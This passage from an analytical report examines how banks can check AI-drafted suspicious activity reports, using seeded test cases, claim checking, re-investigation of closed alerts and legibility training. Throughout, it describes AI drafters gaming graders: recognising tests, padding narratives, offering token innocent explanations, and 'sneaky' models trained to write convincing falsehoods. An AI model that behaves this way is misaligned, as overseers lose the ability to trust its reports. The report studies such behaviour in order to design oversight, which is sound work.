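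The documents strongly suggest that people can have a legal duty to review decisions and still barely review them. All four causes of automation bias may have contributed, but the scorecards and the low appeal rate point mainly to the lack of any penalty for approving denials. The record doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. One patient kept appealing the denial of a $350 blood test until an independent doctor overturned it, seven months after the test. Most patients would not have persisted, whether or not Cigna was right.

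The closest equivalent to PXDX in a bank is software that recommends closing thousands of alerts that look harmless, which an analyst then confirms. SAR drafting is less similar, because PXDX didn't draft anything and a SAR takes far longer to review than a mismatched code. Deciding not to file a SAR also saves the bank money, as denying a claim did for Cigna. Patients can appeal a denial, but when a bank wrongly closes an alert, only the launderer knows.

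### Police drafts that disappear

AI-drafted police reports resemble SARs more closely because an official signs a narrative that a language model wrote. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, turns the audio, but not the video, from an officer's body camera into a report. The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer should add observations, though the officer can delete them instead. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's own system.

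A 2025 investigation by EFF, an American digital rights group, found that Axon's police-report tool, Draft One, keeps neither the first draft nor any later version, so nobody can tell afterwards which words came from the officer. The activity log shows that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. An Axon product manager said the company didn't store the draft "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

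Axon defended Draft One in a statement to Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. The company also said that police have long saved only the final version. That is true of reports officers write themselves, but those have only one author. With Draft One, the difference between the versions is the only lasting record of how well the officer checked. Axon had told one police department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting an unread draft.

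EFF describes the research on time savings as mixed. Some agencies reported no real savings and others were enthusiastic, though their own data varied within a single department. A small saving could mean that officers check the drafts carefully or just that the tool is slow to use, and nobody can tell which without the drafts.

The Draft One record doesn't show that officers approve false reports, because the evidence needed to show this no longer exists. Officers also have an advantage over compliance staff because they were at the scene and can compare the draft with their memory, while the reviewer of a suspicious activity report (SAR) must rely on the file.

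A bank can avoid Axon's problem cheaply by storing every first draft beside the filed version. It would have to read the changes carefully, because an officer who corrects commas in every draft will seem more diligent than one who changes a single sentence, even if that sentence named the wrong crime. The bank's lawyers might share Axon's worry about disclosure, since examiners could criticise the stored drafts too.

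### Medical notes and billing codes

Doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for the doctor to approve. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a study of these tools at several medical centres in which burnout among clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. But American doctors bill insurers with codes, and insurers pay more for a more complex visit if the note supports it, so the wording of a note can affect the payment.

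*Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* describes how vendors' sales pitch has moved from saving doctors' time to increasing revenue through more intensive coding. In July 2025 Ambience Healthcare advertised that its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance". Clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (2026) said the tools didn't help them see more patients, but many valued them for complete notes, help with coding, and wording that satisfies payment and compliance rules.

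*Large Language Models in Surgery* cites another study, in which a combination of AI and remote human scribes raised "financial productivity" by 12.1% within 50 days. This is only weak evidence that billing codes rose. If doctors saw no more patients, the extra money must have come from billing more per visit, but the clinicians who said they saw no more patients weren't in that study, and financial productivity isn't a count of billing codes.

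Even a clear rise in codes would have two possible explanations. Suppose a doctor treats a patient's diabetes and also adjusts their blood pressure medicine, but used to record only the diabetes. If the scribe records both, the note is more complete and the higher bill is correct. But if the patient only mentioned an old blood pressure problem and the scribe lists it as a condition the doctor managed, the note is inflated. The two notes could read identically, and a busy doctor might approve either. An auditor would have to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits to tell them apart.

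A longer SAR is ambiguous in the same way. If narratives name more accounts and list more warning signs after a bank adopts an AI drafter, the drafter may be including facts that tired analysts used to leave out, or it may be adding whatever quality control reviewers like to see. Finding out which requires comparing the narratives with the case files.

The incentives differ. A fuller SAR may get a bank a smoother review, but it earns the bank no extra money. An insurer that pays for an inflated note also has a financial reason to challenge it. Padding in a SAR takes up the investigator's time, but the investigator can't charge the bank for that time and may never learn that the extra detail was padding.

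## Ways to test and reward detection inside a bank

Investigators seldom tell a bank whether its SARs helped, so the bank can often judge drafters and reviewers only by whether reports are approved. It can judge them better by testing them on cases whose answers it already knows, or by having someone repeat part of their work. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from airports, police software and AI research.

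### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed among real ones. Airports use seeded cases in threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener spots it, and the screener gets regular feedback.

Screeners need this practice because real bombs are rare. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss a larger share of targets when targets appear in 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. They also decide faster and look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

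Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The hit rate doesn't show that the projections make screeners better at finding real bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest this only as a likely benefit of the feedback.

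A bank could create a fictitious customer to test every step from the alert onwards, or put one false sentence into a real draft to test only the reviewer. False sentences add less work because the reviewer has no extra drafts to read. They also make checking more rewarding. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the software plants errors in another 8%, an officer who takes half an hour per draft finds an error every five hours instead of every 25. The software must remove each planted error before filing, or the bank will send the authorities a false report.

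Axon, the maker of Draft One, offers police departments a similar setting, described by the company in *Reporting Live*, that adds obvious errors an officer has to remove before submitting a report. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. Axon's chief executive conceded that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". EFF found that Draft One keeps no original drafts, so a department that leaves the setting off has little other evidence of how carefully its officers check the reports.

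Planting a flying squirrel in a report tests whether the officer read it, but not whether the officer compared it with what happened. A better test for a SAR reviewer would be to plant the sentence "A review of related accounts found no connections" in a case where the search had failed. The reviewer could catch the error only by opening the case file. A bank should also vary the errors it plants, since workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught changed digits far more often than broken rules.

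Regulators can run such tests too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority built a tool that uses test data to measure how well firms' software identifies sanctioned people and companies, according to its *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023). The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that firms' systems identified the right party in 90% of alerts when the name matched exactly, and in 75% when it had a small change such as a different spelling. Some systems ignored one-word names or couldn't handle long ones.

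Firms could hardly have discovered this from real customers. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) found that 95% of the firms that reported on their screening had found no true match among their clients since 2022. Those firms may have had no sanctioned clients, or their software may have missed them, and they can find out which only by testing the software.

### How seeded tests go wrong

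People may learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 8% for images projected onto bags and 65% for those projected onto loose items in trays. Screeners who look for these flaws could get a high score without getting better at finding weapons.

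A customer that a bank invents as a test could look odd, with a newly created profile and a textbook pattern of deposits. A real file with the names and dates changed would be more convincing. An AI drafter that has learned what its grader rewards is more likely to recognize the test.

Managers can also weaken a testing programme. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that some American airports had turned off threat image projection for long periods because it didn't work with new X-ray machines. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results. The agency in charge used the results to replace images that were too easy and reassess those that screeners often missed. Reassessing missed images is sensible if they are unrealistic, but it could also remove the hardest realistic threats.

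Projected images test only the person at the X-ray screen. American airports also test more of the process by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items, roughly 6,500 times a year according to GAO. A bank has a similar reason to use some fictitious customers as well as false sentences planted in drafts, because planted sentences can't test whether an analyst wrongly closes an alert before anyone writes a draft.

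### Two drafters, ranked both ways

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI drafters. It gives each one 100 seeded files like Calder's, with the names changed, and counts a case as caught if the draft includes the linked accounts and the company receiving the money.

| | Drafter A | Drafter B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that reviewers approve | 98% | 90% |
| Seeded cases caught | 60% | 85% |

A bank that chose by approval rate would buy A, and one that chose by seeded cases would buy B.

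Suppose the bank writes 1,000 SARs a year, and 100 of them concern cases with a hidden link of this kind. If the drafters do as well on real cases as on seeded ones, A will report the link in 60 cases and B in 85. Reviewers will send back 20 of A's drafts and 100 of B's. At half an hour each, B's 80 extra corrections take 40 hours, or 1.6 hours for each of the 25 extra links it reports. That is much less than the time the bank spends on an average SAR.

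With 100 seeded cases for each drafter, the margin of error on the 25-point gap is about 12 points either way. With 20 cases each, it would be 27 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Giving both drafters the same cases makes the comparison more precise.

The bank also needs innocent seeded cases, because a drafter that described every customer as a money launderer would do very well on the guilty ones.

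If the bank then trains or selects drafters based on their scores on the seeded cases, those scores become a proxy reward too, so the bank would have to keep some cases secret from the vendor and replace them regularly. Most of the work is writing new cases that an experienced investigator would find believable.

### A judgement before the draft

Reviewers who have read a persuasive draft can't easily tell what they would have concluded without it. Before the software shows the draft, a bank could have the investigator read the case file and write down what seems to be happening, whether to file a report and which facts matter most.

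Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations alone did. Chanda and colleagues' study can't show how much answering first helps, because all its doctors answered before they saw the model's advice.

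Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly argues that police officers should describe an incident before they watch the video, because later information can change what they remember. A report that an AI drafts from the recording only summarizes evidence the court already has, while the officer's own account is separate evidence. A compliance officer has no memory of Calder's deposits to protect, but forming an opinion before reading the draft still provides a second opinion, which signing the draft does not.

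If reviewers record their judgement before reading the AI draft, the bank can use seeded cases to count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading it, and how often from wrong to right. A supervisor can also ask why an investigator who first suspected a funnel account approved a draft about structuring.

An investigator in a hurry could write "suspicious, recommend filing" every time. Requiring two specific facts from the file would make this harder, though the investigator could still copy them from the alert. The main drawback is the time spent reading the file. If that takes half an hour, requiring it for a random tenth of drafts would add an average of three minutes per draft. The software should reveal that a case is in that tenth only when the investigator opens it.

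Stanley also suggests that officers dictate their own account and let software transcribe and tidy it. An investigator could dictate the findings on Calder in the same way. That would save less work than automatic drafting, but the reasoning would remain the investigator's own.

### Checking claims against the file

Software can compare each claim in a draft with the bank's records. If the draft states that two people deposited $5,200 in Atlanta and $4,600 in Chicago on 19 March, it should cite both transaction numbers so that a simple program can look them up. A claim about a search should cite the search log, so that "No connections found" would fail the check if the log showed an error.

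This check has a serious weakness as a reward, since the structuring narrative about Calder would pass it. A drafter could also improve its score by making fewer claims, or only claims that are easy to look up. A bank therefore also needs to start with the important facts in the file and check whether the draft includes them. That is harder because someone has to decide which facts are important.

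A person can check a few of the claims that software can't, chosen at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc showed that if a claim depends on J requirements and at least one of them fails, checking one requirement at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J.

If one of a narrative's 12 claims is false, checking one claim at random catches the error 8% of the time, and checking four different claims catches it 33% of the time. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to clear an individual narrative, but they are much better for monitoring a drafter. If a drafter puts one false claim in every such narrative, checking one random claim in each of 30 narratives has a 93% chance of exposing at least one.

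The drafter must not be able to influence which claims the reviewer picks. More checks give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc account for this and show that splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough. If a reviewer handles each check correctly 97% of the time and checks all 12 claims, an entirely true narrative will pass only 69% of the time.

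### The April 2026 triage study

Torres and colleagues combined claim checking with tests of whether the stated reasons for a decision are the ones that matter. Their system handles triage, the early decision to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case to an investigator. It works in four steps:

1. Software collects relevant evidence, including bank policy, the customer's profile, transactions and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier.
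2. A language model recommends a decision and cites an identifier for each important claim. It lists contradicting or missing evidence separately.
3. A checking program looks for invented identifiers and for amounts or dates that don't match the evidence. If it finds any, the model has to correct them.
4. The system changes a fact or removes a piece of evidence that supposedly drove the decision, then runs the model again. These are called counterfactual checks.

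Suppose the model escalates Calder's case, citing a device shared by four accounts. If the system deletes the device records, the model should become less confident and stop citing them. If it gives the same recommendation for the same reasons, its decision didn't depend on the shared device.

Torres and colleagues tested the system mainly on artificial data, including 20,000 alerts modelled on a real bank's records. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many innocent alerts each method escalates for every 100 suspicious alerts in the data.

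| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated, out of 100 | Innocent alerts escalated | Citations that exist | Sentences their citations support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | 355 | n/a | n/a |
| Machine learning on transaction networks | 71 | 83 | n/a | n/a |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 | 62% | 54% |
| Language model with evidence retrieval | 73 | 76 | 96% | 83% |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 75 | 67 | 98% | 88% |

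The full system escalates far fewer innocent customers than the simple rules do, but it misses three more suspicious alerts in every 100. It therefore saves investigators time but doesn't find more crime. A bank that cares mainly about missed cases might reasonably keep the rules as well.

Most of the improvement over the language model alone came from retrieving evidence. Counterfactual checks added two suspicious alerts per 100 and removed nine innocent ones, but they improved the explanations more. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the full system adjusted its reasons properly 76% of the time, compared with 57% for retrieval without the checks and 39% for the model alone. The rate of wrong numbers fell from 11% for the model alone to 6% with retrieval and 3% with the checks.

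The explanation scores are less impressive than they look. The system rewrites any answer with an invented citation before the researchers count invented citations, so it should do well on that measure. The 88% score for supported sentences is more informative, but a sentence counts as supported if the cited evidence simply contains the same names and figures. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help people decide.

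Running a language model several times per alert also takes time and money. Torres and colleagues suggest using the full process only for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, with one or two counterfactual checks each. But an alert that the first filter wrongly rates as harmless would then skip all the checks, so a bank should also send a few randomly chosen low-rated alerts through the full process.

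### The innocent explanation

A drafter that only lists warning signs makes every customer look guilty, and the systems at OCBC and in *FlowShield* could do this. A bank could require each case file to include the best innocent explanation, the evidence for it and what would settle the question. For Calder, the draft might say that crews working in four states could be depositing customers' cash wherever they are. Invoices for jobs in Atlanta and Chicago would support that explanation, though the wires to a phone exporter count against it.

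Experiments on AI debate give some reason to expect this to help. A person or a weaker model judges a question after hearing either one advocate or two opposing ones. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, judges did worse with one advocate than with two when the researchers assigned the single advocate the wrong answer half the time. When the advocates were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the advocate had obscured relevant evidence. An AI drafter should be on the wrong side less than half the time, so the benefit in a bank is probably smaller.

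A drafter can easily game this requirement by writing an innocent explanation that nobody would believe, such as ending every file with "The customer may have a legitimate business purpose, but the bank found no evidence of one." The bank can expose this with a counterfactual check, in which it adds genuine-looking invoices to a test copy of Calder's file. If the recommendation doesn't change at all, the drafter isn't weighing the innocent explanation.

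A separate model could also argue the other side and be scored on how well reviewers then judge seeded cases, both guilty and innocent. Rewarding it for winning arguments would only train another model to be persuasive. Either way, reviewers have more to read, so limiting the case for innocence to perhaps 100 words would make sense.

### Re-investigating closed alerts

None of these checks on drafts will find a case that an analyst closed too early. To estimate how often that happens, a bank can pick closed alerts at random and investigate them again from the beginning.

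Suppose it re-investigates 300 and finds no missed cases. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If a bank rechecks a random sample of 300 closed alerts and finds no missed cases, it can say with 95% confidence that it missed cases in fewer than about 1% of all the alerts it closed. With no missed cases, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of alerts in the sample. If the bank finds one missed case, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

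If the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%, a bank that closes 50,000 alerts a year could still have missed nearly 500 cases. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would have to re-investigate about 3,000 alerts without finding a missed case. At three hours each, that would take 9,000 hours, compared with 900 hours for the sample of 300.

The calculation assumes that re-investigation finds every missed case in the sample. If it finds only 70% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.4%. The bank can estimate the share it finds by mixing seeded cases into the sample. If the bank plants 20 wrongly closed cases and the second team finds 14, the team's success rate is about 70%, though 20 cases give only a rough estimate.

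The FCA found that poor handling of alerts had led firms to dismiss real sanctions matches as false ones, which is some evidence that closed alerts contain missed cases. It didn't say how common this was, and sanctions matches are easier to verify than suspicions of laundering.

An investigator re-examining a closed alert should start with the alert and the records, and read the original closing note only afterwards. If they read the note first, they may just agree with it, especially if it is a fluent one written by AI. They also need access to information the original analyst didn't use. If neither of them sees the device records, for example, both will miss the link between Calder and the other accounts.

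A bank also has a reason to avoid finding missed cases, because each one is embarrassing and may mean a report is overdue. The people who closed the alerts shouldn't choose the sample or re-investigate it. The result still covers only activity that raised an alert. To learn about other activity, the bank would have to investigate some customers who had never triggered an alert.

### Scoring drafters on known outcomes

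A bank can test the drafter on old cases that ended in a conviction or in clear evidence of innocence. These can show what the bank didn't know about crime, while seeded cases reflect what it already knows. The bank gives the drafter the file as it stood when the alert arrived, then checks whether the draft includes the facts that later proved important.

This works only if the drafter has no access to the answer. Torres and colleagues sorted their alerts by date, used the earliest 70% for training and tested the system on the latest 20%. They also kept the test cases out of the system's library of past cases. A bank's language model may also have been trained on news reports about a famous prosecution, so recent and obscure cases are safer.

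A drafter can game this test by naming every account and company in the file. To discourage this, the bank could count only what appears in the first 150 words. It could also ask the drafter for the probability that each case is laundering and score the answers with a proper scoring rule, as Ni and colleagues proposed for banks.

The test takes little work to run once the cases exist, but few cases will qualify, and the crimes among them will be ones that somebody has already caught. The *KONTOGRAPH* simulation showed how unrepresentative detected crimes can be. A drafter that does well on the test could still miss newer or better-hidden schemes.

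Torres and colleagues recommend testing a system first on artificial data, then on past alerts without letting it affect any decisions, and only then using it with human approval. The trial on past alerts also lets a bank compare a new drafter with its current process on the same cases. If the two disagree about an alert that an analyst closed, that alert is a good candidate for re-investigation.

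### Training models to write answers that others can check

All these methods test a finished drafter, but developers have also tried training models to produce work that a weaker checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model to get school maths problems right, with no reward for clarity. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so convoluted that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

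They then trained a large model together with a much smaller checker, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model played two roles, a "helpful" one rewarded for correct and convincing solutions and a "sneaky" one rewarded for wrong but convincing ones. In each round, the researchers retrained the checker with the latest tricks included.

The checkers became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful model's solutions faster and more accurately. The sneaky model's mistakes became subtler and harder for people to spot, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The helpful model's solutions were clearer but less often correct. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

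One of their tests shows the risk of training a model to win approval. They rewarded the model only for convincing the checker, whether or not its answer was right. The model could learn to win approval from checkers a thousandth of its size while getting fewer than 20% of its answers right, until those checkers had been through about four rounds of training. If a bank trains a drafter against a fixed, simple grader, the grader gets no such training.

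Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. They trained one model to solve problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a checker could verify them, without changing the answers. They also reduced the translator's reward when it made a wrong answer look convincing. The pair got 56.9% of the problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a version of the older method. The models were small, the problems were school maths, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

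Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests splitting investigation from drafting. A bank that did so could train its drafter to make the findings easy to check without changing them.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and is rewarded for finding and fixing its own mistakes. Its developers also trained a model to check the proofs and added another check on whether the faults it reported were real. An automated grader for SAR drafts would need a similar check, because if it reported false problems, it could lead the drafter to remove true statements.

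More capable models don't automatically seem to write clearer reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether weaker models could finish problems using parts of the written reasoning of 12 stronger ones. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less, but the tendency was weak. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for usefulness, while the third most accurate ranked first. The paper also found that publicly available reward models, which score answers during training, didn't favour the more useful reasoning. A bank that wants checkable narratives will probably have to reward them deliberately.

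Kirchner and colleagues' method needs problems with known answers. A bank has these for some questions, such as whether a narrative matches the transactions, but seldom for whether the customer is a criminal. It could therefore train a drafter to be faithful to the file, and test its reviewers by having a sneaky version of the drafter write realistic false statements that would be hard to spot.

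## What the rules ask banks to show

A bank is more likely to pay for seeded cases and re-investigations if its examiners care about the results. American examiners judge a bank largely on its anti-money-laundering programme, which by law must have at least four parts: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. A bank can show it has all four by producing documents. In a 2025 speech that FinCEN (2026) quotes, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that supervision had too often involved a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

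Examiners' preferences influence AI drafters indirectly, through banks' quality checks. For example, an examiner criticises a bank because some narratives lack dates. The compliance manager adds dates to the quality checklist, the checkers send back drafts without them, and the vendor adjusts the drafter until its drafts pass. This can happen even if nobody involved prefers form to substance. A change in what examiners ask for could therefore change what drafters are rewarded for at many banks at once.

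### The October 2025 answers

In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators published answers to four questions about SARs. The agencies explained that the law, which the answers didn't change, had never required some of the work banks were doing.

In October 2000, FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb", that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, this suggestion became, in practice, a requirement to review the customer again after every SAR. Twenty-five years later, FinCEN explained that banks have no such duty if their ordinary monitoring can detect further suspicious activity.

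According to another answer, a bank doesn't have to document why it decided not to file a SAR, although FinCEN had encouraged banks to do so in 2006. If a bank does document the decision, a short statement is usually enough, with more detail for complex investigations.

At FinCEN's 2020 estimate of 25 minutes per decision, a bank that closes 10,000 cases a year without filing would save about 4,200 hours a year by not writing up those decisions.

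Dropping the closing note should also reduce defensive filing, because closing a case would then take even less work than filing a SAR. In the earlier example based on Takáts's model, a SAR takes half an hour and the note takes 25 minutes, so selective reporting could be the bank's cheapest choice only if an investigation took 14 minutes or less. Without the note, that limit rises to about 85 minutes.

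The drawback is that a closed case may leave no record of anyone's reasoning. If an analyst closes the Calder alert in April and writes nothing, whoever reviews another alert in August won't know whether anyone compared the login devices.

A bank can re-investigate closed alerts without the notes, because it has the transactions. It can count the missed cases in its sample, but it will struggle to explain why they were missed. The first analyst may have overlooked the deposits in Atlanta and Chicago, seen them and accepted a poor explanation, or never opened the account. Better software might fix the first problem, training might fix the second, and a lighter workload might fix the third.

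The change also makes examination more lopsided, because an examiner can criticise a narrative that a bank filed but not a closing note that it never wrote. This gives the bank a small reason to close doubtful cases, though the risk of a penalty for a missed case is still a reason to file them.

How much the bank loses depends on how useful the notes were. A line such as "activity consistent with customer profile" never gave anyone much information, and an AI drafter can write a persuasive reason for closing almost any case. An automatic log would be a better record. It could list the records the analyst opened and the searches that ran or failed, without taking any staff time. The October answers leave banks free to keep such a log but don't call for one. A bank could also use 900 of its 4,200 saved hours to re-investigate 300 closed cases, but the answers don't encourage this.

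### Establishing and maintaining a programme

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change to what examiners look for. The proposed rule covers 11 types of financial firm and replaces a 2024 proposal that FinCEN withdrew after firms complained that it was too prescriptive.

Under the new proposal, a bank has an "effective" programme if it has done two things:

- *Established* the programme, which means designing policies, testing, training and a compliance role that suit the bank's risks, and updating the design when those risks change significantly.
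- *Maintained* it, which means carrying out that design "in all material respects".

This definition doesn't mention whether the programme helps anyone find crime. In 2020 FinCEN considered a definition with three parts, one of which was giving the authorities information "with a high degree of usefulness". The 2026 proposal repeatedly mentions usefulness as an aim, but a bank could meet the new definition without showing that any investigator had used its SARs.

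FinCEN warns banks against "paper programs" that meet the technical requirements without detecting money laundering. For example, if a bank's testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk but the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk, its programme isn't reasonably designed. The warning is useful, but in this example the bank's testing has already found the problem, and a bank that tests only its paperwork might never find it.

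The October answers confirmed that deposits near $10,000 don't by themselves require a SAR. The April proposal adds that a bank shouldn't dismiss such patterns as unimportant without checking for links to other crimes, such as drug trafficking. In Calder's case, an investigator who followed both would look beyond the 31 deposits and have a good chance of finding Northgate.

### A higher bar for enforcement

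The distinction between establishing and maintaining a programme would determine when regulators can act. They could act as they do now against a bank that hasn't properly established a programme. Once a bank has properly established one, they could take major action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. FinCEN's summary of the proposal describes such failures as "the most serious deficiencies".

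Suppose the search for linked accounts fails once, and the bank files the structuring narrative about Calder. That would probably be an isolated failure, too small for a major action. If the search had failed in every case for a year and managers had ignored warnings about it, the failure would look systemic. FinCEN's examples of such failures include repeatedly ignored warnings and monitoring systems that fail to capture a material volume of transactions.

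The higher bar would apply only to banks and only to actions based on the programme rule. The duty to report suspicious transactions comes from a separate regulation, and the proposal wouldn't affect criminal liability.

Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking a significant supervisory action under the authority it has delegated to them. They would have to send FinCEN the evidence and give it 30 days' written notice, or less if an unsafe practice required it. They would have to consider FinCEN's views but would not be bound by them.

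Consulting FinCEN could bring in better information, because a bank examiner mostly sees the bank's files, while FinCEN runs the database that investigators search. FinCEN says the consultation is partly meant to provide information on the "effectiveness and impact" of a bank's programme. But GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use SARs, so FinCEN may often have little to add. The consultation would also happen only when a bank was already in trouble, which is too late to help it choose between two drafters.

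### Are "demonstrable outputs" substance or form?

The proposal would give banks credit for using AI well. When deciding whether to act against a bank, or reviewing another regulator's plan to do so, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given law enforcement highly useful information. The director would also consider innovative work, including work with AI, "producing demonstrable outputs" that show the programme is effective. A small bank with low-risk customers wouldn't be expected to contribute as much.

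Credit for outputs is better than credit for merely owning an AI system. However, FinCEN doesn't define the term, and one of its questions to the public asks how the director should take such outputs into account. Banks would therefore choose what to demonstrate, at least at first, and every obvious choice could improve without the bank finding more crime:

| Output a bank could show | How it could improve without better detection |
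|---|---|
| Less staff time per SAR | Reviewers check the drafts less carefully |
| Fewer false alarms | The bank makes its monitoring less sensitive |
| More SARs on national priorities, such as fraud | The drafter adds the right keywords |
| More requests from investigators for supporting documents | Narratives leave out facts that investigators need |
| More seeded cases caught | The vendor trains the drafter on those cases |

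Seeded cases are the best of these, because the bank can prevent the problem by keeping the cases secret from the vendor. They would be more convincing if the examiner supplied them, as the FCA does when it tests British firms' sanctions software with its own data. An American examiner could bring 50 case files and count how many of the resulting drafts mentioned the linked accounts. Because the result would be a number, this test would also be consistent with FinCEN's wish that examiners not substitute their "subjective judgment" for the bank's.

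The proposal might weaken another source of pressure to test AI. Since 2011, two American banking regulators have had guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. FinCEN shares some banks' concern that this approach is too burdensome and poorly suited to money-laundering controls. It may well be right, since regulators didn't write the guidance with laundering in mind. But if banks tested their AI less and still got credit for its outputs, regulators would have less reason to believe those outputs.

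### The rule's status in December 2026

The proposal isn't yet law. The public had until 9 June 2026 to comment on it. According to Morrison Foerster, three banking regulators proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The firm's update of 26 October still describes the rules as proposals. A September event notice, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), also advised banks on preparing for a final rule that FinCEN hadn't issued.

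No final rule had appeared by early December. FinCEN plans to give firms 12 months to prepare, so even a rule issued this month wouldn't take effect until December 2027. Meanwhile, banks are choosing and tuning their AI drafting tools under the old programme rules, with the October answers as the main change.

### What supporters want

Banks generally like the proposal. The Clearing House (2026), an association of large banks, supported it jointly with the Bank Policy Institute as a move away from "check-the-box" compliance. Their main worry is that many of its most important principles appear only in the preamble published to explain the rule, not in the rule itself. This matters for AI drafters too, because the warning about paper programmes is also in the preamble.

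Community banks don't want small mistakes to count against them, so ICBA (2026), which represents them, asked FinCEN to make clear that an effective programme doesn't have to be perfect. The request is reasonable, because if examiners treat every missing date as a failure, a bank will reward its drafter for never leaving one out.

Other responses show that the proposal might reduce the pressure on banks less than supporters hope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours limited regulation, warned that asking whether a programme produces "useful information" is more subjective than applying clear rules. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*, suggests that FinCEN's new role might restrain other regulators or lead FinCEN to add its own penalty to theirs. CSBS (2026), which represents state regulators,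 would prefer the consultation to be optional.

The objection about subjectivity has merit, because a bank can at least know from a checklist what it has to do. If it doesn't know how an examiner will judge usefulness, it may keep all the old paperwork and add a report on how useful its programme is, which an AI could also draft.

### Why critics expect weaker supervision

The main critics also support a shift from paperwork to results, but they doubt that this proposal would achieve it. In its comment letter, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. argues that when banks miss corrupt money, it is seldom because they lack a policy. Usually, staff have ignored warning signs or closed alerts too quickly. These are failures to maintain a programme, which the proposal would make harder to punish.

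A bank's failures can also be concentrated in one part of its business. Transparency International U.S. gives the example of monitoring that works for ordinary accounts but not for private banking, and wants the rule to state that such a failure can be significant. This amendment would matter for AI drafters because they can also fail unevenly, as Naik and colleagues found with complex cases. A bank with mostly simple cases could report a low overall error rate and still mislead investigators about the customers of most concern.

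The group also wants FinCEN to state that a drop in SARs or alerts doesn't prove that a programme has improved. The bank might have removed false alarms, but it might also have cut staff and stopped looking for suspicious activity.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, criticises the proposal for a different reason. Its comment, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), argues that a sophisticated launderer needs only one gap at one bank. It cites a Chinese network that allegedly moved $92 million through North Carolina branches of three of America's largest banks between 2022 and 2024. The network split up its deposits to get past routine controls, much as Calder did. This did not require any bank's programme to collapse, so regulators might not be able to show a systemic failure at any of them.

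The two sides disagree most about who should judge the risks. FinCEN argues that banks know their customers better than the government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies replies that a bank sees only its own part of a scheme, and that an examiner may notice a new method before it appears in any bank's procedures. Both are right about different facts. Only Calder's bank can compare the logins on its four linked accounts, but if Northgate receives money from accounts at five other banks, only someone with access to all five banks' reports can see that.

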